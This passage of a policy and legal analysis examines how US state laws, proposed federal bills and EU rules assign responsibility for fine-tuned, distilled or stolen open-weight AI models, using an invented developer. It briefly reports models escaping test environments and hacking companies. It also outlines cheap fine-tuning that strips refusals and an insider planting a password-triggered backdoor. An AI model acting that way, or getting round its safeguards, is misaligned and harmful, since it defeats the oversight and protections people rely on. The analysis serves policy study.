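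The statement recommends three measures. Two, tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, have little to do with modification. The third is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei thinks tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might help reduce it.

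Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The letter's main example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it before anyone attacks. Each side may be right about its own example, in which case a single rule for all open weights would be wrong for one of them.

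Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) sides with the letter. Masnick compares open models to open-source software, whose flaws people tend to find and patch sooner because anyone can read the code. The comparison applies to accidental flaws but not to deliberate misuse, because most people who run a program want the patch, while someone who has removed a model's refusals will keep the modified copy.

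Masnick's criticism of mandatory testing is more persuasive. The tests could become a box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect them from competition. Amodei's plan would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, but a small company with a very capable model would still have to pay for the tests.

Both sides have clear commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei rejected accusations that Anthropic was shielding its closed-model business from competition. Nvidia, which put the letter together, according to Masnick, sells chips that people need to run open models.

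In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expresses doubts about both positions. He calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous. It supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. If failure blocked publication, the testing rule would work much like SB 1047's ban on release.

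Alexander also doubts that open weights can last in their present form, because anyone can retrain a published model to hack. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He expects a limited disaster to come first, perhaps a costly hack or a small anthrax attack, and thinks governments would then act quickly. He admits that this warning might not come in biology, since attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. He also gives too little weight to the limits of a late ban, which would stop new releases but leave the model used in the attack on thousands of hard drives.

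Some lawyers have looked for rules that don't require a choice between open and closed models. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommends regulating capability, risk and "enforceable controls" instead of openness alone. Once a developer publishes a model, however, it can no longer enforce any controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work after that, but only "at the right chokepoints".

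American law may also limit any rule that requires official permission to publish weights. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing system should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. SB 1047 required no licence. A developer made its own judgment before release, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment in court.

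### What SB 53 kept

SB 53 has one provision aimed directly at tampering. It requires large frontier developers to describe, in their published frameworks, their approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (wording as reproduced by AGORA). The practices must address both insiders and outsiders.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
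|---|---|---|
| The developer's duty | Put reasonable protections in place | Describe its practices and follow them |
| Type of modification | "Unsafe" | "Unauthorized" |
| Copies protected | Those the developer controls | Those with unreleased weights |
| Testing for later modification | Required | Not mentioned |
| Shutdown | Required | Not mentioned |

The change from "unsafe" to "unauthorized" matters for companies that sell fine-tuning. If a client with a valid account uses Northlake's service to train away a model's refusals, the modification is unsafe, but it may well be authorized because Northlake's own service carried it out at the client's request. If an employee secretly trains the model to obey anyone who types a certain password, the modification is plainly unauthorized, and Northlake's framework should describe how the company would prevent it.

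SB 53 does not define "unreleased". The public can use a hosted model, but its weights stay on the developer's servers. The sensible reading is that those weights are still unreleased. Otherwise, the provision would stop protecting them on the day customers started using the model, when thieves would have the most reason to steal them.

The provision does not cover published weights. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model, and deployment includes publishing the weights. A developer about to publish weights would therefore have good reason to check whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. But the law does not require this check, and a developer could write an accurate framework that covers only tests of the unmodified model.

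The word "unauthorized" also appears in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer's duty to report an injury may depend on its licence. If Northlake publishes a model under a licence that allows any change, a stranger who removes the refusals is acting with authorisation. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the same act is arguably unauthorised, and Northlake may have to report any injury that results. A developer could therefore reduce its reporting duties by choosing a more permissive licence. A court might avoid this result by reading the provision as covering only break-ins at the developer, but the text does not include that limit.

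### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The testing also had to cover whether someone could combine the model with other software or use it to create another frontier model. The March 2026 amendment removed this requirement, which was similar to SB 1047's rule on protocols.

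The amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law largely follow SB 53's approach to frameworks, and neither seems to add a duty to keep published models safe from modification. Illinois does require yearly outside audits, so from 2028 auditors should be checking whether developers secure their weights as their frameworks describe.

### The EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the safety and security part of the EU's Code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of that pressure. Jailbreaking means getting past a model's refusals with cleverly written requests, without changing its weights.

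Under the same sentence, developers are to take account of how they release and distribute the model. If Northlake keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, its safeguards mainly have to withstand jailbreaking. If it publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model freely, so the safeguards have to withstand that too.

The Code has no general exemption for open-weight models. The AI Act relieves free and open-source models of some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Code does treat published weights differently in a few places:

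- Developers may stage access to a model, for example by not offering the weights for download at first.
- The duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.
- That duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

Signatories must also test their models with about as much skill as the people likely to misuse them. Those people can fine-tune a model whose weights are published, so a developer that tests only whether the original model refuses harmful requests has probably not done enough. OpenAI's tampering tests on gpt-oss are a good example of what adequate testing might involve.

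No known method makes a model's refusals reliably survive fine-tuning, so the critics' argument against SB 1047 could also apply to the Code. The words "appropriate" and "sufficiently" allow a reply. A developer has to show that the remaining systemic risk is acceptable, which it can do without durable refusals if the tampered model is not very dangerous, perhaps because the developer left hazardous material out of the training data or because the model is not capable enough. Neither would be true of a model like Northlake's Model D, so the developer would probably have to keep the weights private.

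There is some evidence that companies can accept this. OpenAI signed the Code and published gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, also signed. But Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused, citing legal uncertainty. The gpt-oss release was also an easy case, because even the tampered version fell short of OpenAI's biological threshold. And the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the companies that signed in 2025 were not yet risking much.

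## Who answers for a modified copy of a model

A derivative model is a copy of a model, changed or unchanged, that the law still links to the company that trained the original. If a modified copy harms people, the law can hold that company responsible, or the person who modified it, or both, or neither.

The original developer knows the model best, usually has the most money, and took the one irreversible step by publishing the weights. But it can't see or stop what strangers do with their copies. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, criticizes policy proposals for too often assuming that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which is often not how open-source development works.

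Responsibility for a modified model seems to belong to whoever modified it, but that person may be anonymous, live abroad or be unable to pay damages. Holding the original developer responsible as well gives victims a better chance of compensation, but the richer party may end up paying for the other's conduct. Legislators rarely intend to hold neither responsible, but some statutes come close to doing so because of how they define a developer.

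### SB 1047's limit on fine-tuning

SB 1047 had the most detailed rule. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, or a copy fine-tuned up to a limit. A modifier passed the limit if the fine-tuning both used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and then became a developer with the same duties as the company that trained the original.

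The operations threshold was harder to reach than the $10 million threshold. If a chip performs a million billion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $25 million. The dollar threshold would have mattered only if computing had become much cheaper or a state agency had lowered the operations threshold, which it could have done from 2027. No agency could change the dollar threshold. Calvin explains that the bill's author added it in August 2024 so that smaller fine-tuning projects would never create duties.

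Another August amendment counted only the fine-tuning a person had done themselves, since someone who downloads a model may not know how much others have already done to it. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to catch people who split up a project to stay under the limit. But strangers acting honestly could still have produced a model that no developer had to answer for. Suppose four research groups fine-tune the same copy in turn, each using 10^25 operations. No group has reached the limit, so none is a developer. But the copy has now had 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, too much to count as a derivative, so the original developer could deny responsibility for it too.

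The definition also seems to contain a drafting mistake. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $100 to remove its refusals. The copy would have counted if the same person had removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training data, because the $10 million threshold applied only to fine-tuning.

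Hardly anyone read the bill this literally. Supporters and critics both took it to leave the original developer responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies. A court would probably have agreed, since the literal reading leaves out the copies that most worried the bill's drafters. A court could also have held that a cheaply altered copy was still a "covered model", because nearly all of its training took place before the alteration. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

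### Building on someone else's model under SB 53

SB 53 has no term for derivative models, but a developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. That is how Northlake, the invented company from earlier sections, crossed the threshold. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a phrase the statute doesn't define.

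Counting operations works less well when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, and neither company has. The model would then have no frontier developer under California law, so nobody would have to publish a report on it or tell the state about incidents.

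The reverse problem arises when a stranger makes a small change to Northlake's published model. The copy still took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is still a frontier model, but the stranger is not a frontier developer. SB 53 requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", and Northlake would say that a copy on a stranger's computer is no longer its own. The state could reply that Northlake did almost all of the training. The text supports either answer. Northlake's duty to assess foreseeable risks before it publishes the weights applies whether or not the copy is still its model, because that duty concerns its own decision to deploy.

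### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the new model contains none of the original's weights. SB 1047's definition of a derivative required a "copy" of the original, so a distilled model did not qualify.

New York's original RAISE Act covered distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The law's duties fell on the company that did the distilling, but only if it had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The rule would therefore have applied mostly to large developers making smaller versions of their own models, and a small company copying a rival's model would have been exempt. The March 2026 amendment removed the rule and left New York defining frontier models only by the number of computing operations.

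That count excludes nearly all distilled models. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Generating those tokens with Northlake's 500-billion-weight model would take about 5 × 10^24 more, at roughly two operations per weight per token. Even if regulators added the two figures, the total would be about 6 × 10^24, below both the EU and American thresholds.

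There is a reasonable argument for leaving distilled models out of these laws. If a rival distils Northlake's model without permission, Northlake has no more control over the result than over a competitor's independent work, so holding Northlake responsible would be harsh. Regulating the distiller is easier to justify, since it chose the training data and can test the finished model. The New York rule, now removed, was the only provision in these laws aimed at the distiller.

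### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing its training used, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

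Northlake trained its model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so a company modifying it would have to use about 3.7 × 10^25 to become responsible for the modified copy. That means further training on roughly 12 trillion tokens, compared with 30 trillion in Northlake's own run. That much extra training has probably given the model abilities that Northlake never had a chance to test, so it makes sense for the modifying company to take over responsibility. The Commission expected few modifications to reach this threshold at first.

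A relative threshold, though, oddly allows more modification of larger models before a company becomes a provider. A company that uses 10^25 operations to modify a model becomes a provider if the original took 2 × 10^25 to train, but not if it starts from Northlake's larger and presumably more dangerous model.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act can apply to models that a company never releases to the public. Keeping a modified model in-house may therefore not exempt a company from the Act's duties. A bank that retrained a model on a huge scale for its own staff should check whether it has become a provider.

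### Why counting operations misses the removal of safeguards

By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations.

SB 1047's limit was 3 × 10^25 operations, five million times what this fine-tuning uses. On the same assumptions about chips and prices as before, the fine-tuning costs about $5, or several times that if the chips run below full speed. Ten million tokens is also far more than a person usually needs to remove a model's refusals.

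A lower threshold would not fix this. A law firm that fine-tunes the same model on 10 million tokens of old contracts uses as many operations as someone who trains away its refusals. If a legislature set the limit at 10^18 operations, both would count as frontier developers, along with thousands of businesses and students. A person who edited the weights directly would use almost no computing and would still stay below the limit.

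Measuring spending has the same weakness. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts spending on fine-tuning and modification among a company's "AI-related development expenditures". That total helps to identify a large business, but a change to a model's refusals that costs $5 would be too small to show up in it.

Computing thresholds identify people who do a lot of new development, and those people should probably have a developer's duties. Identifying people who remove safeguards would require a test based on what they changed. For instance, a law could apply to anyone who knowingly disables a frontier model's safeguards against helping with weapons and then distributes the modified model. The earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, at least has a place for such a test, since its defined terms include "material modification," according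 to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

### Two proposals without a computing threshold

A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball puts responsibility on the modifier. Anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" a model's weights is the developer of the fine-tuned model, however little computing they used. The rule is simple, and it spares a company that publishes weights from answering for changes made by strangers. But the word "otherwise" suggests that all fine-tuning is substantial, so the law firm would be a developer too. Whether that is a burden depends on how many duties a statute gives developers.

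By contrast, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model. The liability would last five years from the release. All the frontier developers in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then recover the others' shares.

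Suppose a second frontier developer heavily retrains Northlake's model, the retrained model causes $2 billion of harm, and a court assigns Northlake 30% of the responsibility. Northlake's share is $600 million. If the other company is bankrupt, Northlake pays the full $2 billion and has a worthless claim against that company for the other $1.4 billion.

The five-year limit gives developers an end date, but it is a poor match for the danger. A downloaded model can still be used after five years, and tampering methods may well have improved by then. But a model that old will probably add little to what newer ones can do, so a catastrophe that depended on it would be surprising.

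Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. The second effect is plausible for derivative models. If Northlake must pay for harm caused by a medical company's changes to Northlake's model, it may prefer to sell the medical product itself.

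A separate model bill on product liability, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), has a category for people between the developer and the user. It defines a "distributor" as someone other than a developer or deployer who makes a frontier model or a derivative available in the course of business, including by "fine-tuning for resale". But it defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses a frontier model or makes it available, for themselves or for others. If a fine-tuned copy still counts as a frontier model, almost everyone who would otherwise be a distributor is a deployer, so the distributor category covers very few people.

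### A hobbyist, a medical company and a thief

Suppose Northlake has published its model's weights. A hobbyist removes the refusals and posts the altered copy online. A medical company fine-tunes another copy on 200 million tokens of clinical notes, which takes 6 × 10^20 operations and accidentally weakens the safeguards. In a third case, Northlake has kept the weights private, but a thief steals and modifies them. The table shows who would have duties or liability under each set of rules. Ordinary negligence and criminal law would also apply.

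| | Hobbyist | Medical company | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as most people read it | Northlake | Northlake | Northlake, mainly for failing to take reasonable care against theft |
| SB 53 | Northlake, for risks it could foresee at release | Northlake, for risks it could foresee at release | Northlake, for not following its own security practices |
| EU guidelines | Northlake, as provider of the original | Northlake, as provider of the original | Northlake, for protecting the weights |
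| Ball's draft | The hobbyist | The company | The thief |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Northlake, for five years | Northlake, for five years | Northlake, if the stolen copy is still "its model" |

The hobbyist is the strongest case for a rule aimed at modifiers, because the change was deliberate and its purpose was plain. Ball's draft is the only text here that would make the hobbyist a developer. But it would do little for victims if the hobbyist had no money, and it would give Northlake no reason to consider how easily others could strip the refusals from its model. Northlake knew before release that someone would probably do so. Holding both responsible seems better in this case, as long as Northlake answers for its decision to publish and not for everything the hobbyist does afterwards. A rule against publishing stripped models would also need an exception for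 researchers, who strip models to find out what they could do in the wrong hands.

Someone would also have to prove where the copy came from, which may be difficult if the hobbyist renamed it. Of the rules in the table, only SB 1047 helps with tracing. It required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the actions of a model and its derivatives back to the model.

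The medical company did nothing reckless and may not know that anything is wrong. Harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness scores in the TamperBench experiments, so Northlake could have foreseen the general problem. But only the medical company has the altered copy, and it can compare the copy with the original on the same safety tests. A frontier developer's full duties would be excessive for such a small project. A narrower duty to rerun published safety tests before deploying a fine-tuned model would suit the company better, and Northlake could help by releasing the tests with the weights.

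The answer changes if the company used Northlake's own fine-tuning service. Northlake would still control the copy and could test it or switch it off, so it would have less excuse for leaving the problem to its customer.

Calling a thief who modifies the model its developer is accurate but nearly useless, since someone who steals weights is unlikely to publish a safety framework. Only Northlake could have prevented the theft. SB 1047 and SB 53 both list a developer's "storage" of a model among the activities that can lead to the harm, so a developer can't avoid responsibility simply because it never released the weights. The best argument for leniency toward Northlake is that a foreign intelligence service might defeat even excellent security.

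SB 1047 had another gap when the thief was a foreign government. Its definition of a "person" covered individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a foreign government could not have been a developer. If that government fine-tuned Northlake's stolen weights using more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the copy would no longer have been a derivative of Northlake's model either.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

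On November 19, 2026, three members of Congress, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, which proposes much stricter federal rules. A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The proposal could affect whether open-weight developers may publish a model and whether they must pay for harm caused by other people's modified versions.

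The draft described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Hashim and colleagues contrast the SAFE AI Act's power to block a release with the full licensing system that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create. Under a licence, a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. Under a power to block, the developer may release the model if it meets the standards and officials do not object. By this account, the SAFE AI Act does not require a licence to publish a model. The practical difference may be small for open-weight models. Officials cannot recall a published model, so they have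 a strong reason to block a doubtful one in advance, and a cautious developer would wait for a clear sign that they won't block it. Companies may therefore experience the law as something close to a permission requirement, although it is not one.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Whether that includes a version fine-tuned by someone else depends on what makes a model "theirs", which is also hard to determine under SB 53. It is also unclear whose intent counts. If a stranger retrains Northlake's model to break into banks, the stranger intended the break-ins but Northlake did not. If a customer's harmless fine-tuning leads an agent to attack the wrong company, nobody intended the attack, and Northlake seems more likely to be liable. The provision applies less clearly when a person uses a copy stripped of its safeguards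 to learn how to grow a pathogen, because the person, not the model, acts against the victims. Unless the final bill expressly covers derivatives, open-weight developers would therefore face a greater risk of liability from badly behaved agents than from the weapons cases that dominated the argument over SB 1047.

The sponsors argue mainly that self-regulation is weak. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that companies write their own rules while their models escape test environments and hack other companies. Maloy argues that developers of the most powerful systems should "show they've done their homework" before those systems are widely used. The sponsors also stress that states could adopt stronger protections, that the bill provides for due process, and that the emergency power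 to stop a model is targeted at serious and immediate danger. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text.

This is a good argument for outside testing, since developers were running the models in the incidents Jacobs mentions and outsiders had little way to check on them. It gives less support to liability for modified copies, which played no part in those incidents. The sponsors would need a separate argument for that liability, probably that a company will not think hard about what strangers can do with its weights unless it might have to pay.

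Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main federal bills, but they object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delay is especially risky for derivative models. If open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by six to twelve months, as Casper and colleagues estimated, open-weight models as capable as today's best could be released before the government had authority to test them, and the government could not recall those copies once the rules took effect.

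## Standards of care, penalties and the limits of enforcement

Making a developer responsible for a modified copy has little effect unless a state can prove that the developer broke a duty. What the state has to prove depends on which kind of duty the law uses:

- Reasonable care: the developer must do what a prudent developer would have done, given the risk and the available methods. SB 1047 took this approach.
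- A published plan: the developer must write its own safety plan, publish it and follow it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do this.
- State standards: the state decides what every developer must do. California's November 2026 report recommends this, and AB 1 would move the state toward it.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both rely on civil lawsuits, in which the state generally has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

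### What the state would have to prove

In the earlier hypothetical, the developer Northlake publishes a model's weights, and an attacker uses a copy stripped of its refusals to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people. California's Attorney General now sues Northlake.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that Northlake failed to take reasonable care over its safeguards, or that the risk was so unreasonable that Northlake should not have published the weights. To collect a fine, the state would also have had to link the violation itself to the deaths or to an imminent threat to public safety. If Northlake carelessly skipped its tampering tests, but the best tests of the time would have found nothing, skipping them did not cause the deaths. Causation is easier to show for the decision to publish, because without publication there would have been no copy to alter. The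 state would still have had to persuade a court that the risk looked unreasonable on release day, not only after the attack.

Under SB 53, the 200 deaths would do little to prove a violation. The law allows fines when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. If Northlake promised in its framework to run expert tampering tests before any open release and then skipped them, it broke the law even if nobody was hurt. But if it promised only to test the unmodified model, and did so, it probably followed its framework despite the deaths. The amended RAISE Act works much the same way.

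With a state standard, the Attorney General would have to prove what the standard required and that Northlake fell short. For example, a standard might forbid publishing any model that, after experts have spent $1 million tampering with it, can guide novices through growing a dangerous pathogen. The two sides would then argue about test results, and Northlake's promises would not matter. California has no such standard yet, and whoever writes one will have to decide what budget, data and skill to assume attackers have.

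Victims' families could bring their own negligence suits in all of these cases, since both California texts leave other legal rights intact. A state standard could also help them, because California courts can presume a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and so caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent.

### Reasonable care when no defence lasts

SB 1047 named four considerations for judging a developer's care:

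- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

None was conclusive. The California Legislature also told developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

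Northlake's best defence would be that no known method makes refusals reliably survive fine-tuning, so its protocol was as good as anyone's. An American court considered a similar defence in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

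The comparison only partly helps the state, because radios existed and were cheap, while no court can expect a developer to use a safeguard that nobody has invented. But a tug without a radio can stay in port, and Northlake could likewise have kept the weights on its own servers if it knew that strangers would remove the model's refusals. When safeguards can't last, reasonable care depends mostly on how well the developer investigated the risk and whether it should have published the weights.

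Hand later offered a rule of thumb for such decisions. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose publishing Northlake's weights would raise the yearly chance of an attack with 100,000 casualties by 3 in 10,000. That averages 30 extra casualties a year. If every casualty is a death, valued at the roughly $13 million that US agencies use, the expected loss is about $390 million a year.

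An expert tampering test might cost $5 million. If it had a 1 in 20 chance of persuading Northlake to keep the weights private, it would avoid an expected $19.5 million of harm in the first year alone, so skipping it would be careless. The burden of keeping the weights private is the benefit other people lose. Publishing is careless if that benefit is worth $200 million a year, but not if it is worth $1 billion. The estimated probability of harm could easily be ten times too high or too low, which puts the expected loss anywhere between $39 million and $3.9 billion. The formula therefore gives a fairly firm answer about testing but a very weak one about publishing.

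### Four candidate precautions

Pre-release tampering tests are the best candidate for a general requirement. OpenAI has shown with gpt-oss that a developer can run them, and they cost little compared with training a frontier model. A developer might worry that a bad result would become evidence against it in court, but under a reasonable-care standard, failing to test would also count against it. Under SB 53, however, a developer that never promised such a test can skip it and avoid creating the evidence.

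Staged release also places little burden on the developer, but it counts as care only if the developer decides beforehand which findings would stop the next stage. If Northlake gives partners a month with the model but has already fixed the date for publishing the weights, that month does little for safety.

In the best-known experiment, data filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. That share would cost under $2 million on a $200 million training run. A developer has to decide on filtering before training starts, so a court would have to ask what a prudent developer knew on that date. The evidence on filtering is still mixed for large models. A developer could also satisfy a rule that only required filtering by using a poor filter, so it would be better to measure the finished model's knowledge after fine-tuning.

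Of these precautions, only withholding the weights keeps the hosted safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues recommend setting the capability levels that trigger concern lower for open-weight models, because a host's safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk. Suppose those measures stop nine out of ten people who would misuse a hosted model. If nothing stops any of the ten from misusing an equally capable published model, that model carries ten times the risk. A developer with a fixed risk tolerance should then stop publishing weights at one tenth of the danger it would accept behind its own controls. The real fraction is unknown, and Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

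The main weakness of the reasonable care standard is that a developer learns exactly what it required only when a court rules, perhaps years later and with the disaster in mind. Its main strength is that it changes as methods improve. If someone invents a durable safeguard next year, a developer that ignores it may violate the standard even if the Legislature passes no new law.

### Publishing a weak plan

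SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum for any of them. Northlake could write that it tests open-weight models by having one employee spend $100 on fine-tuning, and it would follow its framework by doing exactly that. It could also weaken the framework later without any official's approval, since a developer that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

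The law also makes an ambitious plan riskier for the company than a modest one. If Northlake promises ten expert tests and completes nine, it has failed to follow its framework, while a rival that promises one test and completes it has complied, even though it knows much less about its model.

According to SB 53's findings, "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section of the law makes due care a duty. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, criticised the final law for trading away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The late changes listed by the California State Assembly included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

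Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices while public bodies verify their claims. That was a reasonable way to treat tampering in 2025, when regulators had little basis for choosing one test over another. But SB 53 provides only weak verification, because it does not require independent audits or let the Office of Emergency Services order an investigation.

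A very weak plan still carries some legal risk. The Attorney General could argue that one vague sentence about testing doesn't "describe" the developer's approach, which would make the plan non-compliant. Victims could also show the plan to a jury in a negligence case.

Outsiders can't see most breaches of a plan, so the state depends heavily on employees to report them. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a covered employee who tells the Attorney General about a violation. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that nobody ran the promised tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower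 law.

### Enforcers and fines

The last column of this table assumes that Northlake spent $200 million on computing to train its model and has $600 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Northlake's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney General | 10% of the cost of the training computing, then 30% for later violations | $20 million, then $60 million |
| SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
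| Amended RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $18 million |

A fine tied to training costs does not necessarily increase with the harm a model causes. Under SB 1047, a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller fine. However, the Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

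SB 1047 also had rules against avoiding these payments. The bill would have voided any term in the licence for Northlake's published weights that made downloaders pay for Northlake's own violations. If Northlake had tried to escape liability by putting the model in a subsidiary with no money, a court could have made the related companies pay.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. A developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every nine minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.8 billion. California could seek separate fines for separate violations, but each altered copy of a model would not count as one, because the violation is the developer's own failure to comply. The publicity from a lawsuit might cost a large company more than the fine.

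New York's amended law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent staff that reads every framework should notice a weak or broken one sooner than an attorney general who hears about it after an incident.

The Commission has the most extensive powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It has been able to use these powers over general-purpose models since August 2026.

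No fine under SB 53 seems to have been made public in the law's first eleven months. This is weak evidence that developers complied, because it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met the reporting threshold. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

### A safe harbor for open weights

American AI laboratories want legal room to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor, which would protect laboratories from antitrust liability if they met certain conditions. A laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

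The think tank argues that Chinese models have become the global default for open weights partly because American releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around. It also says independent tests found the Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack. Regular American releases might give businesses a better-tested alternative. Publishing older models might add little danger if equally capable ones were already free to download.

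A schedule is hard to combine with an irreversible decision. If Northlake has promised a model by June and the evaluators have doubts in May, everyone involved will feel pressure to publish. Northlake would need to state in its promise that a failed evaluation delays the release for as long as necessary. The evaluation would also have to include attempts to tamper with the model.

Laboratories may not want the trade either. Antitrust protection would not protect Northlake from a negligence suit over a modified copy of one of its models, and the scheme would require it to publish more models that could lead to such suits. A laboratory that valued its legal safety more than cooperation would decline. Competition lawyers may worry that companies allowed to cooperate on security will also discuss prices or release dates.

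Legislators could instead create a safe harbor from liability for harm by treating a developer as careful if its model passed a specified tampering test. This would give open-weight developers more certainty than a reasonable-care standard, but it would give them no reason to do more than the test required, even after attackers had found better methods. Setting an expiry date for the test would help with later models but not with those already published, so the test would need a wide margin of safety.

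### State standards and embedded evaluators

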